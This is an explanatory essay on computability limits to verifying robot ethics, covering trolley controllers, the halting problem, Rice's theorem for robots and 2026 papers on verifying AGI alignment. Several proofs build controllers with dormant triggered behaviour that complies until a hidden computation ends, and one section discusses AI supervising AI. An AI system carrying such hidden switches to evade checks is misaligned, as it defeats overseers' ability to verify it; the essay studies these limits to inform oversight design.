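# Can an Observer Determine from a Robot's Program How It Will Act in a Moral Dilemma?

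## What is the observer being asked to determine?

An autonomous robot, such as a self-driving car, senses its surroundings, works out what to do and does it with little or no human help. People who build, buy or regulate these robots often want assurance beforehand that they will follow rules such as traffic law, the laws of war or a code of professional ethics. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) asked whether an observer who can read a robot's program and follow the robot at work can "always tell" whether it will obey given rules of law or ethics in every interaction with other robots or with humans. The observer may be a person, an institution or a piece of software. They concluded that, under stated assumptions about robots and observers, no general method can do this for all robots.

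They ask whether an observer can also determine how robots act on ethical dilemmas "(in the observer's view)". The words in parentheses mean that the observer decides which situations count as dilemmas and which resolution is right, but has no say in what the robot will actually do. They mention Kant, who on their account believed that every moral problem has exactly one correct resolution, and they point out that this is a different sense of "decidable" from the one in computer science. An observer could share Kant's belief and still not know what a particular robot will do.

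### How a program fixes a robot's next action

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann describe a robot's control program as a short start-up part followed by a cycle that repeats for as long as the robot is on. Roboticists call this the sense-plan-act cycle. The robot reads its sensors and updates its record of the surroundings. It then computes the actions open to it, selects one, and carries it out, for instance by moving or messaging another robot.

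What the robot does in one pass of the cycle depends on its program, on its internal state (the data it holds at that moment) and on the situation as it senses it. In symbols, a program $\pi$ takes an internal state $q$ and a sensed situation $S$ and yields an action $a$ together with a new internal state $q'$:

$$\pi(q, S) = (a, q')$$

The next pass uses the new state and the new sensor readings. If the program is deterministic, as the 2021 report assumes, the same $q$ and $S$ always give the same $a$.

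A toy controller for a driverless trolley shows why the program alone does not determine what the trolley will do. The trolley can stop, keep straight or turn onto a side track. The variable `moves` counts how many times the trolley has used the switch since its last service, because the maintenance rules forbid a fourth use.

```
moves := 0

repeat forever
   SENSE  ahead  := number of people on the main track
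          side   := number of people on the side track
          brakes := do the brakes respond? (yes/no)

   PLAN   if ahead = 0                       then action := keep straight
          else if brakes = yes               then action := stop
          else if side < ahead and moves < 3 then action := turn
          else                                    action := keep straight

   ACT    carry out action
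          if action = turn then moves := moves + 1
```

Suppose the brakes fail with five people ahead and one on the side track. If `moves` is 0, the trolley turns and one person dies. If `moves` is 3, the same program with the same sensor readings keeps the trolley on the main track, and five people die. The action also depends on what the sensors detect. If fog hides the five people, the controller registers `ahead = 0` and keeps straight whatever the value of `moves`. So an observer who has read the whole program and can see where everybody is standing may still predict the wrong action if they don't know the value of `moves` or of `ahead`.

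The internal state matters even more in a robot that learns. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann leave learning out of their model, but they note that two copies of the same robot may respond differently to the same situation if they have had different experiences.

### Four different tasks

"Telling how a robot will act" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

The simplest task is to predict one action. The observer knows the program, the robot's internal state and the situation it has sensed, and works out what the robot will do next. For the trolley controller, the observer can do this by hand in a few seconds.

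A much larger task is to establish that a robot obeys a rule in every situation it could meet and with every internal state it could reach. Some rules of this kind are easy to prove for the toy controller. One is "never turn onto a track where the sensors count at least as many people as ahead". Only one line leads to a turn, and it requires `side < ahead`, so the rule holds whatever the counter and the sensors show. But the controller breaks the rule "if the brakes fail, choose the track with fewer people" as soon as `moves` reaches 3. An observer who only watched the trolley would need to see four emergencies with no service between them before the fault appeared. A single bad run is enough to refute the claim that a robot always obeys a rule, but good runs can establish it only if they happen to cover every possible case.

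An observer may instead have to judge an action as it happens, or just before, in time for somebody to step in. Most of the 2021 report concerns this task. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann allow the observer live access to the programs, internal states and sensed situations of both robots in an interaction. But the observer must be able to judge any robot running any valid program, and must reach a yes or a no while there is still time to intervene.

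Judging an action afterwards requires no prediction. The observer needs a trustworthy record of the action and a standard to judge it by. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) recommends that autonomous machines carry a data logger comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder, with digital signatures so that nobody can alter the entries later. For the trolley, a log that included the sensor readings and the value of `moves` would explain exactly why five people died, but the observer would still need a standard to decide whether the maintenance rule should have counted for more than their lives.

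Two distinctions apply to all four tasks. The first is between inspection, which means reading or analysing the program without running the robot, and monitoring, which means following the robot's inputs, internal state and actions while it runs. Inspecting the toy controller gives the observer a full set of conditional statements, such as "if the brakes fail, the side track has fewer people and the counter is below 3, the trolley turns." Monitoring gives the current value of the counter. The observer needs both to predict the next action. In a follow-up report, *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) treated the two sources of knowledge separately. They first considered an observer who has only the program, then one who may also run a finite test on the robot before giving a verdict.

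The other distinction is between a prediction of what the robot will do and a verdict on whether that is right by some standard. An observer may have either without the other. An engineer may know for certain that the trolley will turn but have no settled opinion on whether it should. A philosopher who cannot read the code may still be sure that it should.

The 2021 report combines both into a single yes-or-no answer. The observer has a device, called a P-module, that outputs "yes" if an interaction satisfies a property P and "no" if it does not. P can be any condition on behaviour, such as acting ethically by a stated code. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accept that two observers' devices may disagree, since each represents only what its own observer considers ethical. This removes most of the moral difficulty from the problem. Once an observer has specified which of two options is ethical,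 the observer only has to find out which one the robot will take, so the report's impossibility results are essentially about prediction.

### Genuine dilemmas and other hard choices

In everyday speech a dilemma is any painful choice. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent in a moral dilemma ought to do one thing, A, ought to do another, B, can do either, and cannot do both. With O for "ought" and C for "can":

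$$O A, \quad O B, \quad \neg C(A \wedge B)$$

A genuine dilemma meets one further condition, that neither requirement overrides the other. A conflict in Plato's *Republic* fails this condition. You have borrowed a weapon from a friend, who has since gone out of his mind and wants it back. You ought to return what you borrow, but the duty to protect people from harm plainly overrides that here, and you can return the weapon later. Jean-Paul Sartre's student is harder to classify. His brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to leave and fight, but his mother lived with him and had no other consolation in life. Some readers think this case looks like a dilemma only because the consequences are uncertain, and that the student ought to go if he could be sure of making a difference to the war. Others hold that the two obligations weigh the same and that no further facts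 would settle what he ought to do.

The clearest candidate for a genuine moral dilemma comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and that both will die if she refuses. Ranking moral rules doesn't help her choose, because the same rule supports saving each child. Philosophers disagree about whether even this is a genuine dilemma, since one can argue that her duty is just to save one child or the other.

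An agonising choice can still have a right answer. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an epistemic conflict, one requirement prevails over the other, but the agent cannot tell which. Englert and colleagues give an example. A runaway trolley is heading for an empty track, and a villain is pulling the lever to send it towards some workers. You can stop her only by shooting her. Unknown to you, the switch has rusted solid, so she cannot divert the trolley and your shot would do harm for nothing. The right action is not to shoot, but you cannot recognise this without knowing about the rust.

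Another kind of case is the choice of the lesser evil, which includes the original trolley problem. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one man on the second. The driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, and cannot keep both. Foot thought it clear that he should do the least injury he can. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reported that everybody she had asked said the driver may turn, and some said he must. So few people regard this as a case in which every option is wrong.

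Thomson was puzzled by how the driver's case fits with others. A surgeon could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs, but everybody she asked said that the surgeon may not. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. The surgeon would be killing one person to avoid letting five die, whereas the driver kills somebody either way. Thomson objected with a third case, in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by stands next to the switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he kills nobody and merely lets five people die, so on Foot's principle he may not throw the switch, but Thomson felt that he may. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that she later stopped believing she had been right to reject Foot's solution, and argues that this change of mind was a mistake.

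A controller built into the trolley is in the driver's position, and a robot posted at the trackside is in the passer-by's. Even if both moved the switch in the same way and caused the same casualties, an observer who follows Foot would approve of one and condemn the other, because the verdict depends on facts about the robot's role that are not in its program.

These differences also appear when no one's life is at stake. A care robot brings a patient her evening tablets, and she refuses them. If the tablets are vitamins, her right to refuse clearly outweighs the small benefit, and the robot should take them away. If they are antibiotics and the robot cannot tell whether she understands what they are for, there may well be a right answer, but the robot lacks the facts to find it. In a third case, she understands perfectly, her infection will probably return if she skips the dose, and she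 asks the robot to tell no one. The robot's code requires it to keep a patient's confidence and to report risks to the nurse. It can do either but not both. If neither requirement outweighs the other, the robot is in a genuine dilemma.

The robot will still act when the moral question has no answer, because its control program produces an action in every pass of the cycle, and saying nothing to the nurse counts as an action too. How hard that action is to predict is unrelated to how hard it is to judge. If the brakes fail with one person on each track, the toy controller's condition `side < ahead` is false, so the trolley keeps straight. Any observer can predict this from the code without knowing the value of `moves`, although the choice between the two lives is evenly balanced. With five people on one track and one on the other, most observers would agree on the moral verdict, but the prediction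 depends on a maintenance counter.

The dilemmas in the 2021 report are not genuine by the philosophers' definition. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann use a trolley case and stipulate that, to the present observer, going left is ethical and going right is not. The observer may not answer "I don't know" or call the two options equal. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that their argument does not depend on dilemmas. It needs only situations in which a robot has one option that the observer approves of and another that the observer does not, such as in an operating room, in the cabin of a spacecraft or on the approach to a traffic light. Their theorems therefore cover dilemmas only as one case among many. The computer science does not depend on whether a genuine dilemma has a right answer, which is a question for moral philosophy.

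### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The claim that no general method exists requires an exact definition of "method". Here it means an algorithm, a finite list of instructions so precise that a machine can follow them without judgement. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing defined this idea mathematically with what is now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table that fixes what happens next for each combination of internal state and symbol under the head. The machine is slow and primitive, but Englert and colleagues note that every known digital computer is equivalent to it in what it can compute. In this report, "algorithm" can therefore mean a program in any ordinary programming language.

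The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. For example, a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop if such a number exists, and otherwise it will run forever. If you run a program that stops, you will eventually see it stop, but if it never stops, waiting will never establish that.

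No algorithm solves the halting problem for every program and every input. The usual proof, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out in a few lines, is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that somebody has written a program H that always gives the right answer: H(p, x) returns "halts" if program p stops on input x, and "runs for ever" if it does not. A program is itself a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, as compilers do every day. Then anyone could write this further program:

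```
program q, with input p:
   if H(p, p) = "halts"  then loop for ever
   else                       halt
```

On input p, q does the opposite of what p does when p gets its own text as input. If q halts on its own text, then H(q, q) returns "halts", which sends q into the endless loop, so q does not halt. If q does not halt on its own text, then H(q, q) returns "runs for ever", and q halts at once. Both cases are contradictions. Everything in q apart from H is trivial to write, so H cannot exist.

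Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Englert and colleagues explain that any program written to solve the halting problem will, for some inputs, wrongly predict that a program halts, wrongly predict that it doesn't, or fail to answer. A checker can still give the right answer for many programs, including those without loops or jumps, which always halt.

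Hamkins and Nenu found that the halting problem does not appear in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit the paper with this result. The paper doesn't use the word "halt", since Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the endless digits of a number. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether any given program will ever print a certain symbol, which Hamkins and Nenu call the printing problem. An algorithm for either problem would yield one for the other, so they think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the halting result.

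The older version of the question, whether a machine that runs for ever will at some point print a 0, is more natural for robots. People want to know whether a care robot will ever do a particular forbidden thing in its years of service, not whether its program will end. Englert and colleagues similarly observed that embedded systems are not supposed to terminate, so they asked whether a program ever executes a given instruction, and showed that this too is undecidable.

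Rice's theorem extends the halting result to all non-trivial semantic properties of programs. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program computes, not on how the program is written. Returning 0 for every input is a semantic property, whereas having fewer than a hundred lines is not. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Each such property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

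Always acting ethically, by some stated code, seems to be such a property, because it concerns a program's behaviour rather than its wording, and some robots would have it while others would not. But Wiedermann and van Leeuwen explain why Rice's theorem does not carry over to robots as it stands. The theorem deals with programs that take one input, compute, and either deliver a result or never finish. A robot's program runs without a set end and, instead of a final result, generates an unbounded stream of pairs, each made up of a sensed situation and a response. Unlike a Turing machine, which works only on its tape, the robot also interacts with its surroundings, so what it senses next depends partly on what it has just done and partly on surroundings it does not control.

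The requirement to respond in time is the biggest obstacle to applying the standard proof of Rice's theorem to robots. That proof uses a program that must finish an unrelated computation before starting its real job, and it relies on the fact that the program never starts the job if the computation never ends. A valid robot program must produce an action in every pass of its cycle, within a finite and usually fixed time, so it cannot wait for a calculation that might never end. The standard proof also combines programs freely, and Wiedermann and van Leeuwen point out that this may not be possible for robots of different makes and designs. A version of Rice's theorem for robots therefore needed its own proof.

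## Can an observer tell from the program alone?

Seven years before van Leeuwen and Wiedermann published their report, Englert and colleagues connected the halting problem with a moral choice. They described four trolley cases, and in each new case they removed a reason somebody might fail to do the right thing.

In their opening case, a trolley is speeding towards children who are playing, and you can divert it only onto a track where men are working. Neither option is simply right. In the next case, the trolley is heading harmlessly for an abandoned track, but a notorious villain is standing at the switch, ready to send it towards some workers. You are too far away to do anything except shoot her. She is deciding at that moment to renounce evil and let the trolley pass, so you ought not to shoot, but you cannot know this while her choice is still open. Free will plays no part in the case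 of the rusted switch. The villain does pull the lever, and you go wrong only because you don't know about the rust.

In the last case, the railway repairs the switch and orders an automatic controller for it. The engineer who built the controller turns out to be the villain, who seems to have repented. She delivers it in person with its complete source code. A guard must hold her until he has established whether the software could ever, on any sequence of input signals, direct a trolley onto a track where people are working. He must keep her in custody if it could, but eventually release her and let her install it if it could not. The code determines which action is right, so the guard has all the information he needs. Englert and colleagues made no claim about human guards, but they proved that even with this information, no guard controlled by a computer program can make the right decision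 for every controller the engineer might deliver.

The switch controller corresponds to the robot here, and the guard is an observer who can rely only on inspection. His suspicion is realistic because software can contain code that runs only after a particular trigger. Englert and colleagues mention the Michelangelo virus, which became active on a certain date, and German state spyware with dormant functions that would have violated the constitution if activated. They also describe a future army whose drones land on suspicious cars to read the autopilot's program, with orders to use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious.

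### Why a fast program is no easier to check

The engineer might promise that her software runs in linear time, meaning that for some fixed number $c$, it finishes within $c \cdot n + c$ steps on every input of $n$ binary signals. This seems to remove the difficulty, since the halting problem is about programs that may run forever and hers always finishes.

Englert and colleagues proved in their Proposition 10 that the question remains undecidable. The guard receives a program A, a marked instruction $i$ in it, and a number $c$ for which the promise is true. He must determine whether any input makes A reach $i$. In the story, $i$ sends a trolley at the workers.

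The proof shows that a method for answering this question would also solve the halting problem. Take any program B and any input y for it, and write this controller:

```
program A, with input z:
   n := length of z
   run B on input y for n steps
   if B has halted then  (i)  send the trolley to the workers
   else                       send the trolley to the empty track
```

The controller ignores everything about its input except the length. With an efficient way of counting, simulating $n$ steps of B takes time proportional to $n$, so A keeps the engineer's promise. Suppose that B halts on y after a million steps. Then every input of a million signals or more sends the trolley to the workers, and every shorter input sends it to the empty track. If B never halts, no input of any length does harm. In short:

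$$\text{some input makes } A \text{ reach } i \iff B \text{ halts on } y$$

The translation from B and y to A is mechanical. A guard program that classified every such controller correctly would therefore let us determine, for every B and y, whether B halts on y. No program can do that, so no such guard program exists.

The promise of speed doesn't help because the guard has to consider infinitely many inputs. Each run is short, but longer inputs let B run further, so all the runs together cover the same endless search as one run of B. If B searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, the guard can clear the engineer only by proving that no such number exists.

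A sensible guard might refuse to release anyone whose railway software contains a search for prime numbers. He would then never free a dangerous engineer, but he would hold some innocent ones, because the controller is harmless whenever B runs forever. A licensing authority could reasonably accept such mistakes, and Englert and colleagues want manufacturers to supply a machine-checkable proof with their software. Their proposition rules out only a guard who never frees a dangerous engineer and never holds an innocent one.

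It also leaves open how often a guard must fail. Englert and colleagues accept that the troublesome programs may be rare and contrived, since a problem counts as undecidable even if a method fails on very few cases. They add that it is hard to define what working for "most" programs would mean, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion depends on how they are encoded.

### Exposing a harmful program and clearing a safe one

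The guard can catch guilty engineers by testing the controller, though he can't clear innocent ones this way. He can run it on every input of length one, then on every input of length two, and so on. Each run ends because of the promise of speed, so he will eventually reach a harmful input if one exists. If none exists, he will go on testing forever, because the tests he has done can never show that the next input is safe.

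The same method works without the promise, but a single run might then never end, so the guard has to divide his time among the runs. He gives the first input one step, then the first two inputs two steps each, then the first three inputs three steps each, and so on. Computer scientists call such a question semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can confirm every "yes" but may never return a "no".

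"Sooner or later" can be a very long time. In the example above, where B halts after a million steps, all of the more than two trillion inputs of up to forty signals would be harmless. Englert and colleagues deliberately gave the guard unlimited time, pointing out that a limit on how long he may detain an innocent person would only make his task harder.

The guard could also search for a proof that the controller is safe while he keeps testing it. This would clear many innocent engineers, because a short argument is often enough, as it was for the toy trolley controller. But it can't clear all of them. Suppose every safe controller had a proof of its safety in some fixed, reliable system of axioms. The guard could check all possible proofs in order of length, alternating with his tests, and one of the two searches would always end. He would then have an algorithm for an undecidable question,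 which is impossible. So in any such system, some safe controllers can't be proved safe. This is a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931.

### A robot that complies until a computation ends

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann called the railway problem "somewhat special" because the right decision for the guard depends on whether another agent's program halts. They wanted a result about any robot and any rule of conduct P worth checking. In their Theorem 1, the observer has the robot's program, may watch the robot for any finite period, and then applies an algorithm that must correctly decide whether the robot's actions will always satisfy P.

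The first step is to define a non-trivial property. For a property P to be non-trivial, there must be a program under which some robot always satisfies P, and a set of replacement actions that would make the robot violate P in some situations that can really occur. It must be possible to swap in these actions between one cycle and the next without interrupting the robot's operation or changing its sensing and reasoning. It isn't enough that some robots satisfy P and others don't.

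The toy trolley controller illustrates this. Let P be the rule "stop for people on the main track whenever the brakes respond", which the controller always obeys. The replacement changes one action, so that the program keeps straight where it now stops. The altered trolley still senses the people and the working brakes, but it runs the people over.

Now take any Turing machine T and build this program:

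```
good := true
set machine T to the start of its computation

repeat forever
   SENSE  read the sensors as usual
   PLAN   if good then choose the action that complies with P
          else         choose the replacement action
   ACT    carry out the action
          if good then run T for 100 more steps
          if T has halted then good := false
```

The robot complies with P for as long as T is running. If T halts, the robot switches permanently to the replacement actions and will eventually be in a situation where they break P. So the robot always satisfies P exactly when T never halts. An algorithm that answered the observer's question for every robot would therefore solve the halting problem, because we could find out whether T halts by writing the program above and using the algorithm to check whether the robot always satisfies P.

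This proof works for robots where the usual proof of Rice's theorem does not, because it runs T only 100 steps at a time. The robot does its job from the start and advances the computation a little in each cycle, so every cycle still ends on schedule.

The proof applies to moral dilemmas in the same way as to traffic rules, such as using the indicator before a bend, because it does not depend on whether the choice is morally hard. Suppose an observer thinks that a trolley with failed brakes should always turn towards the track with fewer people. The complying program can be a controller that makes this turn, and the replacement can be keeping straight. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every robot, whether it will always resolve this dilemma in the way the observer approves.

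An observer who reads this program can still learn exactly what the robot will do before and after T halts. The observer can also run T on a faster computer than the robot's. If T is still running after 100 billion steps, the robot will comply for at least its first billion cycles, which is more than three years at ten cycles a second. But no general method can establish that the robot will always comply.

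The theorem assumes that the observer's method is an algorithm and that it must be right about every valid robot program, however odd. It also assumes that the programming language lets somebody combine pieces of two programs into one. The robots are deterministic and do not learn, but this makes the result stronger, because a method that worked for all robots, including those that learn, would have to work for these too. Requiring all programs to keep their calculations apart from their actions wouldn't help the observer, since the program above already does so.

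The most questionable assumption is that the robot has unlimited memory. T may need more and more memory over the years, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann concede that real robots have limited memory, even if it is many terabytes.

### Rice's theorem for robots

The follow-up report by Wiedermann and van Leeuwen has a simpler definition of non-trivial and assumes much less about how programs combine. It treats a robot as a device with a fixed number of input and output ports, each of which carries one of a finite set of signals. In every cycle the robot reads a situation $s$ and responds with a behaviour $b$, and the pair $(s, b)$ is one interaction. A special output, nil, means that the robot does nothing. Over time the robot generates an endless stream of interactions:

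$$(s_0, b_0)\,(s_1, b_1)\,(s_2, b_2) \ldots$$

The behaviour of a robot R is the set $L_R$ of all the streams it could generate in the circumstances it could meet. Similarly, a property P corresponds to the set $L_P$ of all the streams that satisfy it. R satisfies P if every stream it could generate is acceptable:

$$L_R \subseteq L_P$$

As in Rice's theorem, P is non-trivial if some robots satisfy it and others do not. If finite automata can describe both sets of streams, an algorithm can decide whether one contains the other. But robots with more powerful processors can generate sets of streams that no finite automaton can describe.

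Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume only that one can combine any robot with an idle robot, which can compute internally but never acts outwardly. The combined robot either idles until an internal computation ends and then starts work, or works until the computation ends and then idles forever.

Two of the care robot's duties show why both combinations are necessary. The first is the rule "never disclose what a patient has said in confidence". An idle robot obeys this rule, and a robot that passes on everything it hears breaks it. We can therefore build a robot that idles while it simulates a Turing machine T, a few steps per cycle, and starts passing on everything it hears if T halts. The second duty is the rule "report every health risk to the nurse", which an idle robot breaks by staying silent. For this rule, we can build a robot that reports every risk while it simulates T in the background,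 and goes idle if T halts.

In both examples the combined robot satisfies the rule exactly when T never halts. Every non-trivial property P fits one of these two patterns, because an idle robot either satisfies P or it doesn't. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether the robot satisfies a non-trivial property P. They add that there isn't even a procedure that eventually approves every robot that satisfies P and never approves one that doesn't. The railway guard's trouble with innocent engineers therefore arises for every non-trivial property.

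The proof requires P to be "regular", which involves two conditions. A stream that breaks P must still break it if a finite period of idling comes first, and an all-idle stream that breaks P must still break it if a finite period of any activity comes first. Otherwise, behavior before T halts could make up for the misconduct that follows.

Some properties an observer might care about are not regular, and a few of these are easy to decide. One example is "the robot obeys the code during its first thousand cycles". This property isn't regular because adding a thousand idle cycles at the start would push any violation out of that period. It is still decidable because finitely many signals allow only finitely many input sequences of length one thousand, and an observer could in principle run the program on all of them. The number of sequences is astronomical, but a guarantee with no time limit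 couldn't be checked this way even in principle.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say that being ethical and being legal are easily seen to be regular. That is plausible for prohibitions and for standing duties such as reporting every risk. It is less clear for a duty that a robot need fulfil only once, such as registering with an authority at some point in its service, because one early registration satisfies the duty however idle the robot is afterwards. The theorem as stated does not cover such a duty, but whether a robot will fulfil it is still undecidable, because a robot could be programmed to register only if a background computation halts.

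One-off duties also reverse the asymmetry between proving guilt and proving innocence, because a single run can show that the robot has registered, but no finite record can show that it never will. An observer who wants to detect violations should therefore write duties with deadlines.

Like the 2021 theorem, this result requires unlimited computing resources. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that each robot either has the power of a Turing machine or can send the background computation to an outside computer, which reports back if the computation ends.

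Their theorem has an odd consequence for genuine dilemmas. Suppose an observer's code requires a robot always to keep confidences and always to report risks. A robot that meets the patient who skips her antibiotics and asks it to tell no one will break the code whatever it does. If every robot under consideration might meet such a patient, none of them satisfies the code. Satisfying the code is then a trivial property, and the observer can answer "no" for every robot without reading its program. The answer can depend on the program only once the observer specifies what a robot should do when its duties conflict.

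### Does a time limit make the question decidable?

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argued that Rice's theorem may not apply to moral machines. The theorem covers only semantic properties. Speed is not one of them, because two programs can give the same answers even if one takes a second and the other takes a year.

Fox thinks speed matters morally. An autonomous bus with twenty schoolchildren on board has less than a second to choose between driving off a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist and colliding head-on with a car full of elderly people. If it deliberates too long, it goes off the bluff. One such failure might be forgivable, but Fox would not call a machine moral if it deliberated too long in almost every serious case, however good its eventual answers. If being moral requires deciding in time, then for every moral machine there is a slower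 one that gives identical answers and is not moral. Being moral is therefore not a semantic property, so Rice's theorem does not show that it is undecidable.

On these grounds Fox disputed the conclusion Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) drew from computability theory, that no one could guarantee control over a superintelligent machine. Fox claimed that whether an algorithm could recognise moral machines remains an open question until somebody defines "moral" more exactly. Fox also proved that some non-semantic properties are undecidable too.

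Fox is right that Rice's theorem alone does not settle the matter, but the railway controller comes much closer to settling it. The controller always answers quickly, and it is harmless if and only if B never halts. An algorithm that correctly applied any definition of a moral machine that accepts the harmless versions of this controller and rejects the harmful ones would therefore solve the halting problem. This is true even if the definition includes a time limit, as long as the limit gives the controller enough time to run. The question is also undecidable for the robots of 2021 and 2022, even though they too must respond on time in every cycle.

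A definition could avoid this result by rejecting the controller for how it is written, for instance because it contains a computation unrelated to trains. Fox's analysis supports this approach. Fox argues that we must specify how a machine works as well as what it does to be able to prove whether any given machine has a desired trait. An observer who can impose such requirements on manufacturers has an easier task than one who must judge whatever they deliver, but will reject some programs that would never have done harm.

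### Does undecidability show that machines cannot be moral agents?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, drew a much stronger conclusion about machines that reason explicitly about ethics and have learned their principles from data on human conduct. Passamonti argued that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances and in the time available, and that the halting problem prevents anyone from guaranteeing that such machines can do so.

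The central example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets (especially aircraft), minimising collateral damage, and respecting international law. It has locked its course onto an enemy airbase when civilians gather beside the target, apparently as human shields. The drone must work out whether to abort. If its calculation never ends, it will continue on its course and strike without having decided to do so. Passamonti imagines a separate device, the Moral Checking Machine, whose only task is to determine beforehand whether the drone will reach a decision. Passamonti argues that, because of the halting problem, such a device cannot do this with certainty, and that the drone is therefore not a moral agent.

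The argument wrongly applies a result about all programs to one particular program. Although the halting problem is undecidable, somebody could still prove that a particular drone's program always reaches a decision. A single case is never undecidable, because for one fixed program and one fixed input, either the program that just prints "halts" or the program that just prints "runs for ever" gives the right answer, although we may not know which. Passamonti allows that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions, but the halting problem does not imply Passamonti's further claim that nobody can know this about any decision until the drone has made it.

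Engineers can also make sure that the drone's calculation ends, for example by having it abort the strike if it has no answer within two seconds. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen build a similar rule into their model, where the robot outputs nil and moves on to the next cycle if it does not finish the current one within its limit. The drone in Passamonti's story strikes by default only because its designers made striking the default, a serious moral choice that they could have made differently. With a timer, the drone always acts on time, but an observer may still be unable to establish which action it will take in every future case. This is the difficulty that the robot theorems describe.

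If nobody could ever know whether the drone would decide, that would be a limit on what observers know. A drone that always decides would be no less of an agent if nobody could prove beforehand that it would. If moral agency requires an agent to be reliable and others to have grounds for relying on it, humans must meet the same standard. Passamonti asserts that a human operator would always come to a new decision, even if only to carry on as before, but offers no proof, and people do sometimes freeze.

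So the conclusion does not follow from the halting problem. Passamonti also worries that people cannot understand the moral knowledge such a machine has extracted from its data, and so cannot foresee what it will do in new situations. This worry deserves more weight because it concerns how machines learn, and would remain even if the halting problem were decidable.

### The 2026 papers on undecidability

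Two papers from 2026 apply these arguments to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine from an agent's description whether the agent is an AGI. This claim concerns an agent's abilities, not alignment, which is the task of getting an AI system to act within the limits people set for it.

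The proof also has a gap of the kind that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen took care to avoid. Majumdar considers only agents that keep within a fixed budget of time, memory and other resources, but Rice's theorem is about the set of all programs, including those that never finish. A property that is undecidable over the set of all programs may be decidable within a narrower set. For example, with a finite list of tasks and a time limit on each, an observer could run a deterministic agent on every task and add up the score.

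*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is directly about alignment. It starts from Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem and adds results on finite machines and on systems that rewrite themselves.

The part on finite machines is a reply to Melo and colleagues (2025), who, according to Gumbau Mezquita, proposed to avoid undecidability by restricting AI to finite machines that always halt. The reply relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a table of times, tape cells and symbols. It then constructs a statement that some finite table satisfies if and only if the machine halts.

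An observer can in principle check any given finite system by searching through everything it can do, though the search may be hopelessly long. But no algorithm can determine for every safety requirement whether it holds in all finite systems, whatever their size. The observer of a single robot with known hardware doesn't need to answer that larger question. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the observer of an AGI does, because the system may later turn itself into a different finite system. The railway controller also shows that a guarantee of halting is not enough. It always halts, but the guard's question is still undecidable because there is no limit on the length of the controller's inputs.

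The paper's newest results concern self-modification. Let $\Phi$ be a rule that takes a program and returns its next version. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that what the new version computes depends only on what the old one computed. A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe and must stay unsafe under $\Phi$, and there must be at least one safe program that $\Phi$ makes unsafe. Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether $\Phi$ preserves its status as safe or unsafe, a result Gumbau Mezquita describes as Rice's theorem "one level up". The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status under $\Phi$, which is a non-trivial semantic property of programs.

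The paper then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if an observer already knows that the present one is. This doesn't follow, and an example in the paper refutes it. Call a program safe if it gives an answer on every input, and let $\Phi$ keep the program's answer for input 0 but make it run forever on all other inputs. Every new version is then unsafe, so an observer who knows that the present version is safe can always predict correctly that the next one will not be. The only undecidable question in this example is whether the present version is safe.

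For other kinds of update, the stronger conclusion is true. Suppose that the new version, whatever its input, searches for an input on which the old version returns 0. It gives an answer only if such an input exists, and no algorithm can determine whether one exists for every old version that always answers. The proof is the same as for the railway controller, with the old version returning 0 on input $n$ exactly when B has halted within $n$ steps. So whether an observer can extend a guarantee from one version to the next depends on the kind of update the system makes. An observer with authority over the updates could allow only the kinds for which an algorithm can determine whether the guarantee still holds.

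Gumbau Mezquita also considers using one AGI to supervise another. The argument is that a supervisor that can fully audit an AGI must be an AGI too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This argument holds if the supervisor has to work out for itself what the other system will do. It is less convincing if the system has to supply a proof of its own safety, because a small and simple program can check a proof it could never have found.

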